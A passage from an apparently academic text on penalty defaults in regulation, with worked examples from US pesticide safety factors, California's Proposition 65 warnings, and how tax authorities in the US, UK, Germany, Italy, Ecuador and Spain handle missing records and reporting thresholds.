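According to *Benefits and Risks of Pesticide Testing on Humans* (Needleman, Reigart and colleagues, 2005), Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act (FQPA) unanimously in 1996, with the support of pesticide makers, paediatricians and environmental groups. The Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children, to allow for harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data. The agency may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it would be safe for infants and children.

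The calculation starts from N, the highest dose at which test animals show no adverse effect. The agency divides N by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and then by the children's factor F:

permitted daily dose = N / (10 × 10 × F)

A one-year study of dogs found no harmful effects from the herbicide metolachlor at 9.7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. After dividing that dose by the standard safety factor of 100, the limit for a child weighing 15 kilograms is about 1.5 milligrams a day, or about 0.15 milligrams if regulators apply the extra tenfold factor for children.

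The maker has a reason to pay for a study only if children's estimated exposure lies between those two limits. A pesticide that exposes a child to 0.05 milligrams a day passes with or without the factor, but one that exposes a child to 0.5 milligrams passes only without it. For the second pesticide, a study that led to the factor's removal could save some of its uses.

### How often the factor survives

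Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, reviewed EPA documents from 2011 to 2019 on 59 pesticides, including some drafts. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns for stricter limits. The sample covered the most heavily used pesticides and the ones found most often on fruit and vegetables, as well as 12 organophosphates, a group of insecticides that can harm the nervous system.

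| Pesticides and route of exposure | Number assessed | Number with a factor above 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organophosphates | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Others, short-term exposure in food | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Others, long-term exposure in food | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| Others, swallowed incidentally | 27 | 4 | 15% |
| Others, through the skin | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Others, inhaled | 27 | 11 | 41% |

Outside the organophosphates, the full tenfold factor was even rarer. EPA kept it for 2 of the 31 pesticides assessed for short-term exposure in food and 3 of the 41 assessed for long-term exposure. The other pesticides with a factor above 1 had a factor of 3. GAO had earlier found the full factor in 22 per cent of the decisions EPA made between 1996 and 2012.

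Like the small number of Kyoto adjustments, these low rates don't prove that the default failed. EPA may have removed the factor because manufacturers supplied good studies.

Outside the organophosphates, EPA mostly kept the factor because of gaps in the data. The *Additional File for Application of the Food Quality Protection Act Children's Health* (2020) quotes the agency's reasons. For inhaled 2,4-D, a common weedkiller, EPA had identified a harmful dose but no harmless one, so it kept a factor of 10. Naidenko objects that such a factor makes up for weak data and does not necessarily give children extra protection. But if the aim is to draw out information, this is the right place for a penalty, because a manufacturer can remove it by paying for a better study.

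### New studies or a change of mind

Pyrethroids, another group of insecticides, are the clearest case of the tenfold factor being removed after new research. EPA treats it as two factors of about 3, one for how the body absorbs and breaks down a chemical and one for how the tissues react to it. It had kept the first for pyrethroids because children might absorb and break them down differently from adults. EPA's *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* (2019) reduced the total to 1 after a review of new data found no such difference.

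EPA's handling of chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate insecticide, looks more like discretion. In 2015, after reviewing research on how organophosphates affect the developing nervous system, EPA decided to keep the tenfold factor for them, and it applied the factor to chlorpyrifos in 2016. A year later it reduced the factor to 1 while rejecting a petition to end the use of chlorpyrifos on food. It relied on an unpublished study from the manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences, which measured how strongly the insecticide blocked an enzyme in young and adult rats. Female pups reached the same level of effect at 0.8 milligrams per kilogram as adults did at 1.0, a much smaller difference than tenfold.

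EPA considered the study well designed, but measurements of one enzyme do not show whether lower doses harm a developing brain. The study also does not seem to have been new, because the agency's preliminary assessment of chlorpyrifos had already reported its results. Naidenko points out that EPA used only a single paragraph to replace the factor of 10 with a factor of 1.

EPA scientists recommended a factor of 10 for the fungicide tebuconazole in 1998. The agency reduced it to 3 in 2008, citing an unpublished analysis of toxicity studies. These examples don't show how many removals followed new research, because Naidenko systematically collected the agency's reasons for keeping the factor but not for dropping it.

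EPA can also raise the permitted dose without changing the factor. In 2019 it proposed to base the metolachlor limit on a 1981 rat study, in which N was 26, instead of the 1989 dog study, in which N was 9.7. That would multiply the permitted dose by 2.7. The Act sets a default only for the factor and lets officials choose which study supplies N.

This discretion changes what a study is worth to the maker. Suppose that removing the factor would be worth V, that a study certain to remove it costs c, and that the agency would drop the factor anyway with probability w. The study pays only if

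(1 − w)V > c

If V is $10 million and w is 80 per cent, the maker should spend no more than $2 million. It may spend nothing if it fears the study will reveal a new hazard, since EPA can also set a factor above 10. The disclosure condition in the model of silent factories rests on the assumption that only proof could displace the default. When an official can easily waive the default, a company may do better to wait, or to spend its money on persuading the official.

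The Kyoto rules left such decisions to reviewers from other countries, but EPA judges for itself whether data are reliable. In an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health*, Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont argue that the agency has used this freedom to neglect children's safety.

### Warn, or prove that the risk is low

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, gives officials much less room to waive the default. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable warning" before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical that the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics* (2026).

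A business need not warn if it can show that exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, lifetime exposure must cause no more than one extra cancer case per 100,000 people. For a chemical that harms reproduction, exposure must be below a thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect.

The business bears the burden of proof. In a case Karkkainen describes, plaintiffs sued dentists for not warning patients about the mercury in fillings. The court required the dentists to prove that the risk was insignificant, although the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of risk. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens who sue can keep a quarter of the penalty and recover their lawyers' fees. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) reports more than 5,000 lawsuits and 22,000 formal notices of intent to sue.

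#### Why industry wanted official limits

Under most laws, a polluter gains from delaying an official limit because it can carry on as before in the meantime. Under California's Proposition 65, however, a business without an official limit may have to defend its own risk assessment in court. It can avoid this if the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) publishes a "safe harbour" level for the chemical, below which businesses don't have to give warnings. Karkkainen calls the law the paradigmatic penalty default and reports that the state set nearly 300 such levels with industry's cooperation and without any legal challenges.

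Cranor describes how the state sped up the work in 1994 by issuing about 140 quick estimates of how strongly different chemicals cause cancer. Each took about a day, compared with between half a year and five years of one person's time under the usual method. For the 74 chemicals the state had also assessed by the usual method, 86 per cent of the quick estimates were within a factor of 7.4 of the earlier ones. Firms could appeal if the two estimates differed by more than a factor of four, and none did. Cranor sat on the committee that recommended the quick estimates, so this is partly an insider's account.

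The quick estimates are good evidence that firms stopped obstructing, but weaker evidence that firms revealed any information, because the state calculated the estimates from an existing database of animal studies. The state also set levels more slowly after the early years. It had set nearly 300 within about ten years, but Polsky and Schwarzman reported only "more than 300" in 2020, when the list had over 950 entries.

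#### Products changed to avoid a label

Manufacturers took lead out of taps, crockery, crystal glass and the foil caps on wine bottles to avoid having to warn consumers. According to Karkkainen, California's air emissions of carcinogens fell by 85 per cent between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 per cent nationally. That figure comes from David Roe, the law's main author, and California's other pollution rules may explain part of the difference.

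Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman surveyed companies for a study published in 2025. Nearly 80 per cent had reformulated products to avoid the warnings, according to Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals*. Companies that had acted may have been more willing to respond. The law also doesn't stop a firm from switching to an unlisted chemical that is just as harmful.

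Knox and colleagues found that Americans' exposure to chemicals fell after California listed them, according to Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* Settlement payments from Proposition 65 cases helped fund the study. Schwarzman, a co-author, wants future laws to require testing before and after they take effect, because without it researchers cannot easily separate a law's effect from other causes.

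Roe also told Stanford Law School that once one brand had removed a chemical, its competitors felt they had to follow, because none wanted to be the only one on the shelf with a cancer warning. This is a form of unravelling in which firms reformulate their products instead of disclosing information.

### Labels on guitars and refrigerators

Firms can also become less willing to test as more of their rivals adopt warning labels. Suppose a product would lose $100,000 in sales if it alone carried a warning, and this loss falls in proportion to the share of rivals that also carry one, reaching zero when they all do. If testing costs $40,000 and would show that no warning is needed, testing saves the firm money when fewer than 60 per cent of its rivals carry the label. Above that share, the firm saves money by adding the label without testing.

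OEHHA (2026) states in its guidance to businesses that the warning regulations do not require any testing. From 2018, a firm could use a short label that mentioned cancer or reproductive harm without naming a chemical. OEHHA had intended the label for small packages, but manufacturers put it on refrigerators, guitars, luggage and leaf blowers.

OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021) reports that the agency wrote to 17 businesses in 2019 and 2020 to ask what their short labels were warning about. Some did not reply, and most did not identify an exposure likely to need a warning. A guitar maker said that some of its paint contained two listed chemicals. It did not expect customers to be exposed to them in normal use, but it warned "out of an abundance of caution". Seventeen letters cannot show how common this practice is, though OEHHA concluded that many businesses used the short label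 because it protected them from lawsuits.

A label is also legally safer for a firm than a test. Conversable Economist's *When cancer risk information is useless* (2014) quotes critics who say that a firm that has measured a low exposure may still have to prove it in court, and is unlikely to recover its lawyers' fees if it wins. They count 2,381 settlements between 2000 and 2011. A firm that uses an approved label avoids that risk, and the law sets no comparable penalty for warning of a danger that does not exist. When accepting the default costs less than measuring, the default gives the regulator no new information. A regulator would likewise learn nothing from an AI developer that declared far more training compute than it had used, just to be safe.

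Karkkainen's account of factory pollution helps explain why the same law also cut emissions. A factory that warns its neighbours cannot be sure who is exposed or whether a newspaper notice has reached them all, and plaintiffs have successfully challenged such warnings. Reducing emissions below the safe level is a more certain defence. A manufacturer of consumer goods, by contrast, can print wording the state has already approved. Factories therefore had a stronger reason to cut emissions than guitar makers had to test their paint.

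In 2021 OEHHA proposed to restrict the short label to small packages and to require it to name at least one chemical. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of 119 organisations against the plan, arguing that it would raise costs without solving over-warning (CalChamber 2022). OEHHA later extended the transition to the revised rules from two years to three (*Final Statement of Reasons*, 2024), so the old labels are still lawful in December 2026. Naming a chemical makes a careless warning slightly harder to write, but a firm can still name a listed ingredient without measuring how much of it reaches the customer.

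### Karkkainen's other examples and the critics

Critics call Proposition 65 too harsh, and attempts to pass similar laws failed in at least five other states. Critics of flexible regulation argue that powerful firms will manipulate any system that lets them negotiate an alternative to the rules. Karkkainen replies that a penalty default can limit this manipulation, because a firm that offers too little is subject to the harsh rule.

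Another of Karkkainen's examples illustrates how that reply depends on enforcement. The Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of protected species, but since 1982 they have been able to get an exemption by submitting a conservation plan. For years few did, because plans were expensive and officials seldom enforced the ban. In the 1990s the Interior Secretary, Bruce Babbitt, threatened enforcement to get southern Californian developers to negotiate. By September 2001 landowners and officials had agreed more than 360 plans nationwide, covering 30 million acres and supported by detailed data on species and vegetation. Some landowners said this looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the distinction is a fine one.

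Karkkainen's example from the National Environmental Policy Act is harder to defend as a way of producing information. The Act requires federal agencies to write a long study of any project that would significantly affect the environment. Many agencies avoid the study by adding measures that bring the expected harm below "significant", and write a much shorter assessment instead. Karkkainen sees a benefit because the projects do less damage. Environmentalists object that agencies choose those measures without the research that the full study would have required. The penalty here is the duty to produce information, so an agency that avoids the penalty also avoids most of the research.

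## Tax assessments made without adequate records

Tax authorities must regularly estimate income or spending that only the taxpayer can document. Their defaults range from making a slightly unfavourable estimate to refusing any deduction. In the United States, government auditors have counted how many people filed their own return after the authority proposed a figure.

| What is missing | Who sets the figure | How unfavourable it is | What displaces it |
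|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of business expenses (US, 1930 judgment) | The court | An estimate, which the court may set low | Records or other evidence |
| Proof of travel and entertainment expenses (US, 1962 law) | Congress | No deduction at all | Records of each expense |
| An income tax return (US) | The tax authority | Reported income with few deductions | The taxpayer's own return |
| An income tax return (UK) | A tax officer | Often the last known bill plus 20 per cent, then 50 per cent more for each later year | The taxpayer's own return, within a time limit |
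| Records of prices within a corporate group (Germany) | The tax authority | Up to the unfavourable end of a range of prices | Usable records or other evidence |

### From a rough estimate to nothing

George M. Cohan, a Broadway performer and producer, kept no account of his spending on travel and entertainment. The Board of Tax Appeals found that he had spent a good deal but allowed no deduction because it couldn't tell how much. In *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held that it was inconsistent to find that Cohan had spent something and then allow nothing. He said the Board should estimate the amount as closely as it could, but was free to make the estimate strongly unfavourable to Cohan because the vagueness was his own fault.

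The effect on record-keeping depends on how heavily a court leans. Let e be a taxpayer's true expenses, A the amount a court would allow without records, t the tax rate and c the cost of keeping records. Keeping them pays when

t(e − A) > c

Suppose a salesperson has $5,000 of deductible expenses, pays tax at 30 per cent and would need $300 worth of time to keep records. If a court would allow $4,500 without records, keeping them saves only $150 in tax and isn't worthwhile. If it would allow only $3,000, keeping them saves $600 and is worthwhile. A colleague who spent only $2,000 gains from having no records in either case, provided the court can't tell the two salespeople apart.

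Congress removed that gain for travel and entertainment in 1962. Section 274(d) of the tax code requires the taxpayer to prove the amount, time, place and business purpose of each expense, and courts can no longer estimate what the taxpayer can't prove. With A at zero, the salesperson's records are worth $1,500. But anyone who spends less than $1,000 is now better off giving up the deduction than keeping records, so the tax authority treats some real expenses as zero.

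Regulations soften this rule in two ways. Taxpayers who lose their records in a fire or flood may reconstruct them, and many business travellers can claim a standard daily amount for meals instead of keeping every receipt. These travellers must still prove when, where and why they travelled, which guards against claims for invented trips.

### When an American doesn't file

If someone who owes an income tax return fails to file it, section 6020(b) of the tax code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) work out the tax itself. *A Significantly Reduced Automated Substitute for Return Program Negatively Affected Collection* (2017), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the procedure. The IRS adds up the income that employers, banks and other payers reported, and sends the taxpayer a letter proposing an amount of tax. The taxpayer has 30 days to file a return,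 accept the amount or explain why no return is due. If there is no reply, the IRS sends a formal notice and charges the tax after another 90 days.

The proposed amount is often too high because the IRS leaves out details that would lower it. At the time of the audit, it treated every taxpayer as single or as married and filing separately, even if it had evidence of a marriage, and it allowed one personal exemption and the standard deduction. By law, only the taxpayer can choose to itemise deductions, so the IRS couldn't deduct mortgage interest even when the lender had reported it.

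The IRS's figure can also be too low, because it covers only income that somebody else has reported. A builder who takes most payments in cash may owe less under that figure than under an honest return. Like a factory whose emissions exceed the default, the builder has no reason to report the true amount.

#### How many people respond

The IRS sends up to two notices asking for the missing return before it proposes any tax. TIGTA's *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026) reports the number of notices and of returns that followed them from 2017 to 2025. The 2017 audit cites IRS analysts for the share of people who filed after the IRS proposed an amount but before it charged the tax.

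| What the person received | Share that led to a return |
|---|---|
| First notice, no amount proposed | about 13% |
| Final notice, no amount proposed | about 5% |
| Proposed amount, no refund at stake | 21% |
| Proposed amount, with a refund on hold | 45% |

People who received a proposed amount filed more often, even though they had usually ignored the earlier notices. This suggests that proposing an unfavourable amount prompts more people to file than asking for a return does. The comparison is rough, because the IRS proposes amounts mainly to people who seem to owe significant tax, and the data come from different years.

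Holding refunds may also influence whether people file. When someone claims a refund but has an older return missing, the IRS can hold the money for up to six months. A taxpayer who doesn't respond then risks losing money they were expecting, whereas other people face a debt that the IRS may never collect. People with held refunds had also just filed a return for another year, so they may have been more willing to file anyway.

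The IRS often failed to use this advantage. It had not settled 60 per cent of 21,533 such cases when the six months ran out, and in 8,115 cases it released the refund.

More than half of the people with a refund on hold, and nearly four-fifths of those without one, did not file a return before the IRS charged the tax. Some of them may have responded by accepting the amount or showing that they did not have to file, and others filed later. In a random sample of 103 closed cases, the IRS cancelled the whole charge in 17 after the taxpayer filed a return, and in 10 of those it also paid a refund.

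#### How much money comes in

Between 2011 and 2014, the IRS charged nearly $34 billion in this way. It collected about $11 billion, including tax already withheld from wages, and cancelled about $10 billion. That left roughly $13 billion that it had neither collected nor cancelled.

High tax charges were a poor guide to what people eventually paid. In cases closed between July 2010 and June 2016, the IRS collected about 10 per cent of what it had charged people who seemed to owe at least $100,000, and about 43 per cent of what it had charged everyone else. The large charges may have been less accurate, or those people may have been better at avoiding payment.

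The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has argued that the programme inflates assessments and wastes resources. *The IRS's Reliance on Automated "Enforcement Assessments" Has Declined Significantly* (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2012) points out that the IRS had noticed the poor collection as early as 1991. TIGTA replied that revenue is only one of the aims. It cited an IRS study estimating that handling another 100,000 cases would produce about 73,000 additional voluntary returns over the following three years. Each person could file up to three returns in that time, so this would be about a quarter of the possible total. The figure is a modelled estimate for people who had failed to file for 2009, but it suggests that a default can affect later reporting even if the original charge is never paid.

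A default has little effect if the authority rarely applies it. The IRS sent more than a million of the 30-day letters in 2009 but only about 25,000 in 2016. By then the programme had 78 per cent fewer staff because the IRS could not replace people who left. The IRS had also moved some of the remaining staff to other work and was opening fewer cases. Someone who ignored the first notices could reasonably expect to hear nothing more.

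The same weakness appeared in a recent IRS campaign aimed at high earners. In February 2024 the agency began writing to non-filers, most of whom appeared to earn at least $400,000 a year. By June 2025, 27 per cent of 111,566 cases had ended in a return or a charge. Many people in the other 73 per cent had never faced a default. The IRS had paused 38,824 cases after the first notice and did not lift the pause until March 2026, and another 10,969 cases were waiting for staff.

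The IRS's own method put potential tax in the paused cases at $15.7 billion, or about $404,000 a case. Cases that ended in a return or a charge averaged about $31,000 in additional tax. The two groups may differ, and the larger figure may include tax already withheld, but a thirteenfold gap suggests that many of the IRS's figures would have been far too high. TIGTA could not establish how much the charges themselves bring in, because the IRS does not record returns and revenue separately for each programme.

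### A British estimate that grows each year

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), says it uses estimates to make people file. According to *DMBM518010*, a page of its debt manual, the purpose is to put a charge on the taxpayer's record large enough to prompt a return, a payment or a call for help. Section 28C of the *Taxes Management Act 1970* lets an officer determine the tax "to the best of his information and belief".

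HMRC's *DMBM518040* tells officers who have no better information to estimate the first missing year by adding 20 per cent to the previous year's income tax. For each later year, they may add a further 50 per cent. Someone whose last known bill was £5,000 could face bills of £6,000 for the first missing year, £9,000 for the second and £13,500 for the third.

Few officers can sincerely believe that a person's tax rises by half every year, so the percentages are better suited to prompting a return than to meeting the wording of the Act. The manual partly resolves this by calling the percentages a guide, which officers should adjust for what they know about the taxpayer, the trade and the local economy.

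Taxpayers cannot appeal against the amount. In *M Bartram v HMRC*, a tribunal struck out such an appeal, and Tax Journal's *Determination under TMA 1970 s 28C* reports that the Upper Tribunal agreed. The judges reasoned that Bartram already had a remedy, which was to send in a return. HMRC's *SALF209* explains that a return automatically replaces the estimate if it arrives within three years of the original deadline or within a year of the determination, whichever is later. The rule therefore draws out information more directly than an appeal would, since a taxpayer can't reduce the charge by disputing the officer's method.

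A taxpayer whose bill has risen by more than 20 per cent may still prefer the first estimate. If the true bill is £8,000 and HMRC charges £6,000, the taxpayer saves £2,000 by not filing, before late-filing penalties, unless HMRC later discovers the difference. Larger additions for later years weaken this incentive, but they also increase the overcharge on someone whose business has shrunk. Some people still don't file, and HMRC's *DMBM518020* warns officers that there may be "little point" in issuing them more determinations.

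### The unfavourable end of a price range

Companies in the same group can shift profit between countries through the prices they charge one another, known as transfer prices. German law requires them to keep records showing that these prices resemble what independent firms would have agreed. If the records are missing or useless, section 162(3) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany* creates a rebuttable presumption that the company earned more in Germany than it declared. If the tax authority can only narrow the income down to a range, it may choose the end that is worse for the company.

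Suppose a German distributor buys 10,000 machines a year from its foreign parent at €100 each, and independent firms pay between €80 and €100 for similar machines. If the distributor has no usable records, the tax authority may assume a price of €80, which adds €200,000 to the distributor's German income. Assuming €90, the middle of the range, would add €100,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the lower price costs the distributor an extra €30,000 in tax. The distributor also owes a penalty of 5 to 10 per cent of the added income, with a minimum of €5,000.

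The range limits how harsh the assumption can be. Even the least favourable price in it is one that an independent firm might have paid, whereas HMRC's yearly additions can soon exceed anything the taxpayer has ever earned. A wide range, which usually means good comparisons are scarce, produces a heavier default, as it did with Kyoto's conservativeness factors.

In Germany, a company can avoid the default by producing usable records. Since January 2025 it has had 30 days to hand them over instead of 60, according to Bird & Bird's *Trapped in the (transaction) matrix*. Even a company with good records can be assessed at the unfavourable end of the range if there are signs that its income was higher and a foreign affiliate refuses to help resolve the doubt. One party then pays while another holds the information, as with Europe's carbon border charge. The pressure to disclose is more likely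 to work in Germany than under the carbon charge, because the two companies belong to the same group.

#### A Hamburg disco

An authority also needs a sound basis for its range, and German officials have had trouble finding one for small businesses. The Federal Fiscal Court's *Urteil vom 18. Juni 2025, X R 19/21* (BFH, 2025) concerned a Hamburg disco that took cash in up to five open drawers and recorded only daily totals. A tax inspector calculated what the disco could have earned from the drinks it had bought, but a lower court rejected this and used the finance ministry's benchmark tables for restaurants and bars instead. The table below applies the competing margins for 2013 to €100,000 of drinks.

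| Basis | Margin added to the cost of drinks | Implied turnover |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's accounts | 148.5% | €248,500 |
| Lowest official benchmark | 186% | €286,000 |
| Average official benchmark | 257% | €357,000 |
| The lower court's estimate | 300% | €400,000 |
| Highest official benchmark | 400% | €500,000 |
| The inspector's calculation | 554.8% | €654,800 |

The owner said many customers were schoolchildren, who watched prices closely and came partly for free drinks. He wanted a much larger allowance for free and spilled drinks than the inspector's 10 per cent, but he had no records to support it.

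The Federal Fiscal Court agreed that the poor cash records justified an estimate, but it set aside the 300 per cent figure because the lower court had not explained it well enough for anyone to check. The court also said it had serious doubts about the benchmark tables, which the ministry compiles from about 5,000 audits a year, leaving out businesses that made a loss. The tax office defended the omission by arguing that businesses that keep losing money eventually close, but leaving out loss-making businesses probably makes the benchmarks too high for a struggling bar.

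The court held that data carry less weight as evidence if tax secrecy prevents officials from answering questions about them. Bad records therefore weaken the taxpayer's position, but they don't excuse the authority from justifying its figure. This protects small firms but somewhat reduces the incentive to keep good records, since an owner with no records can now hope to win by attacking the benchmark.

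### People who cannot produce records

Defaults fall hardest on people who are ill, disorganised or unable to pay for help, and these people often owe little. *Tax: HMRC determinations of tax liability* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, gives the example of Nihal, a self-employed man who stopped trading in December 2023 because of a long illness and never filed his final return. If HMRC took a full year's bill of £4,000 and added 20 per cent, it would charge him £4,800 for a year in which he worked for about eight months. If he then missed the deadline for replacing the estimate, he would owe the full amount unless HMRC granted "special relief", which is a last resort.

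American critics object that the IRS counts what people earn but ignores what they could deduct. A lawyer for low-income taxpayers argues in Procedurally Taxing's *The Automated Substitute for Return Procedures* that the IRS should take deductions and credits into account when it relies on other people's reports. TIGTA's sample gives this objection some support. When the auditors recalculated the 103 cases from information the IRS already held, they found that nine of the taxpayers were due a refund. The average difference between the two calculations was $5,688.

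Officials can reply that anyone charged can replace the charge simply by filing an honest return. A neutral or generous estimate would also reward people who don't file at the expense of those who do. When the Taxpayer Advocate suggested concentrating on the kinds of cases in which charges had led people to file, the IRS answered that it chose cases to treat all nonfilers fairly and to raise the most revenue (Taxpayer Advocate Service, *MSP #17*).

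The reply is persuasive for someone who is just putting off the paperwork. It is much weaker for Nihal, because a higher charge can't make him well enough to file, and weaker still when the authority is at fault. In the high-income campaign, the IRS sent first notices in 4,918 cases where the taxpayer had already filed. Most of those returns were on paper, and the IRS took more than a year to record 1,433 of them.

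An authority can keep a harsh default and still avoid many of these errors by applying it more selectively. By law, the IRS cannot include itemised deductions in its own calculation, but it can check old returns before selecting a case. TIGTA recommended doing so and estimated that it would have spared about 10,000 of the 115,515 taxpayers whose cases closed in the year to June 2016. The IRS agreed. Little information would be lost, because a person who is due a refund has no tax to hide.

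### Italy's expected turnover

For tax years 1998 to 2017, Italy used sector studies (*studi di settore*) to tell small firms, before they filed, how much turnover it expected them to declare. The tax authority grouped small businesses and self-employed people by trade and estimated how turnover varied with factors such as staff, floor space, equipment and purchases. Each firm entered its own details in a free program called Gerico, which calculated its expected turnover. The authority was less likely to challenge a firm that declared at least that amount, and could ask a firm that declared less to explain why.

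Some firms declared exactly the expected amount because the system encouraged them to. A firm whose accounts showed less could add the difference on its return. Economists call such a concentration of reports at the favourable edge of a threshold bunching, but here it does not reveal how much firms were hiding, because firms that earned more and firms that earned less can file the same figure. Suppose the expected amount is €100,000. A café that took €130,000 can declare €100,000 and leave €30,000 untaxed. Another that took €80,000 may also declare €100,000, because paying tax on €20,000 of sales it never made is cheaper than a dispute.

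Firms could also lower the target itself, because the program relied on details they supplied. For example, if each extra euro of purchases raised expected turnover by €2, a shop that hid €10,000 of purchases could declare €20,000 less in sales. It would lose a €10,000 deduction, so its taxable profit would fall by €10,000. Understating floor space would not reduce its deductions. Parliament later increased the penalties for false entries, but officials still had to visit a shop to measure its floor space.

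In 2009 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for tax disputes, ruled that the tax authority could not justify a charge solely by a gap between declared and expected turnover, and first had to hear the taxpayer's explanation. This protected honest businesses that had a bad year, but it also made it easier for a dishonest business with a plausible story to escape the default. From the 2018 tax year, Italy replaced the sector studies used to estimate turnover with reliability scores from 1 to 10, and rewarded firms for high scores instead of giving them one turnover figure to reach.

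When firms can see the default in advance, those with high sales can work out how little they can safely declare. Kyoto's reviewers mostly avoided this problem. A tax authority could keep its formula secret, but then honest firms could not tell whether better records would be worth the expense.

### Ecuador's matching costs

*Dodging the Taxman* (2017), by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, examines what happens when a tax authority can check one part of a return much better than another. Ecuador's tax authority compared the revenue on companies' past returns with information from third parties. It notified companies that seemed to have declared too little and asked them to correct their returns. Only some notices included the third-party estimate of revenue. The paper treats the notices as a natural experiment and compares what companies declared before and after receiving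 them.

Companies that amended their returns declared more revenue, and where the notice had given an estimate, they matched it. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also declared 96 cents of extra costs. A company that added $100,000 in revenue would therefore add only about $4,000 in taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, it would owe about $1,000 more in tax, compared with $25,000 more if its costs had stayed the same.

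Some of those costs may have been real. A company that hides sales often hides the related purchases too, and if its true profit margin was 4 per cent, honest accounts would show the same pattern. But a company with genuine receipts usually has good reason to claim them the first time, since they reduce its tax. The amended returns do not show how much of the 96 cents was false, but they do show that a large correction to revenue, which the authority could check, hardly changed taxable profit.

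Matching the third-party total also doesn't mean that a company reported all its revenue. Third parties seldom report cash sales, so their total may be well below the true figure. The authority printed the total in its notice, so a company with more revenue to hide could see how much the authority knew and report only that much. The total worked as a target, much like the expected turnover in Italy.

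A simple calculation shows when inventing costs pays. Let q be the chance that the authority detects a false cost, and suppose that it then collects the evaded tax plus a fine of f times that tax. A company that cares only about its average bill gains from a false cost when

q < 1 / (1 + f)

If the fine equals the evaded tax, a company gains on average by inventing costs whenever the chance of detection is below 50 per cent. This is true however accurately the tax authority estimates revenue, so a company can keep offsetting the estimate with invented costs until the authority checks costs as well.

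A tax authority can discourage false cost claims by accepting a cost only if the supplier has declared the matching sale. A company that wants to invent a purchase then has to find a supplier willing to report income it never earned, and that supplier will want to be paid for the extra tax. This makes false costs more expensive but does not eliminate them, because a supplier that never intends to pay its tax can sell false invoices cheaply.

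## Reporting just below a threshold

Italy gave small firms a figure to aim for when it showed them the turnover it expected, and a legal threshold can do the same. Economists call a threshold a notch if a party's obligations or costs jump there instead of rising gradually. Under a charge of £1 a tonne, a factory that hides one tonne of emissions saves £1, whether it emits 60 tonnes or 600. If instead any factory emitting more than 100 tonnes must pay £5,000 for an inspection, a factory at 101 tonnes saves £5,000 by hiding one tonne. A factory at 60 tonnes saves nothing by hiding emissions, and one at 600 would have to hide 500 tonnes to avoid the fee.

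Let L be the threshold, K the cost of being above it, x a party's true value and k the cost of removing or hiding one unit. A party above the threshold gains by reporting L when

k(x − L) < K

Factories therefore have an incentive to under-report if their emissions are up to K/k above the threshold. If hiding a tonne costs £250 in false paperwork and the risk of a fine, factories that emit between 100 and 120 tonnes will report 100. The 50-tonne exemption from the EU's carbon border charge creates a similar incentive.

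When every factory pays a charge on each tonne it emits, each has a small reason to understate its emissions, and the false figures are spread too widely to notice. A notch, where the charge jumps at a threshold, concentrates the false figures, so reports bunch just on the favourable side of the threshold and thin out on the other.

### Measuring the pile-up

Nobody can observe what firms would have reported without the threshold, so researchers estimate it from firms whose reports are further from the threshold. They sort the reports into narrow bands and count the firms in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around the threshold, and extend the curve across those bands. Comparing the actual counts with the curve gives an excess of firms on one side of the threshold and a shortfall on the other. If firms have only moved from one side to the other, the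 excess and the shortfall should be equal, so researchers leave out more bands until the two roughly match.

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 firms in each €100,000 band of turnover, and researchers find 940 more firms than predicted just below the threshold. Those extra firms would otherwise have filled the first €94,000 above the threshold, and economists use that distance to estimate how far firms lowered their reported turnover.

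Counting the firms that report just below a threshold doesn't show how they got there. A firm may actually have stayed smaller, perhaps by turning down an order. It may have hidden some of its sales. Or it may have relabelled a real amount, for example by moving an expense into another category. To tell these apart, researchers need a second measure that would change differently under each explanation.

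### Spain's €6 million line

In 1995 Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with annual turnover above €6 million. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, and they are more experienced. Tax rates and reporting duties are the same above and below the threshold, so the main benefit of staying below it is less scrutiny. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) studied how firms responded. Their data, described in a 2017 online appendix, cover 285,570 sets of annual accounts from 1995 to 2007 with turnover between €3 million and €9 million.

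In their 2015 draft, they estimate that firms within reach of the threshold lowered their reported turnover by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6 per cent. This average includes many firms that didn't lower their figures at all. Judging by how many still reported just above the threshold, about two-thirds of the firms with a reason to move below it didn't. Those that did lowered their figures by between €276,000 and €520,000.

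Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used firms' costs to test whether firms just below the threshold were hiding sales or had really cut production. A firm that hides sales but reports its costs honestly has high costs relative to its reported turnover. If such firms gather just below the threshold, the ratio of costs to turnover should fall just above it. If firms really cut production, the ratio should rise there, because the firms that cut back are more productive than others just below the threshold and need fewer inputs for the same turnover.

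| Explanation | Materials as a share of turnover, moving above the line | Wages as a share of turnover, moving above the line |
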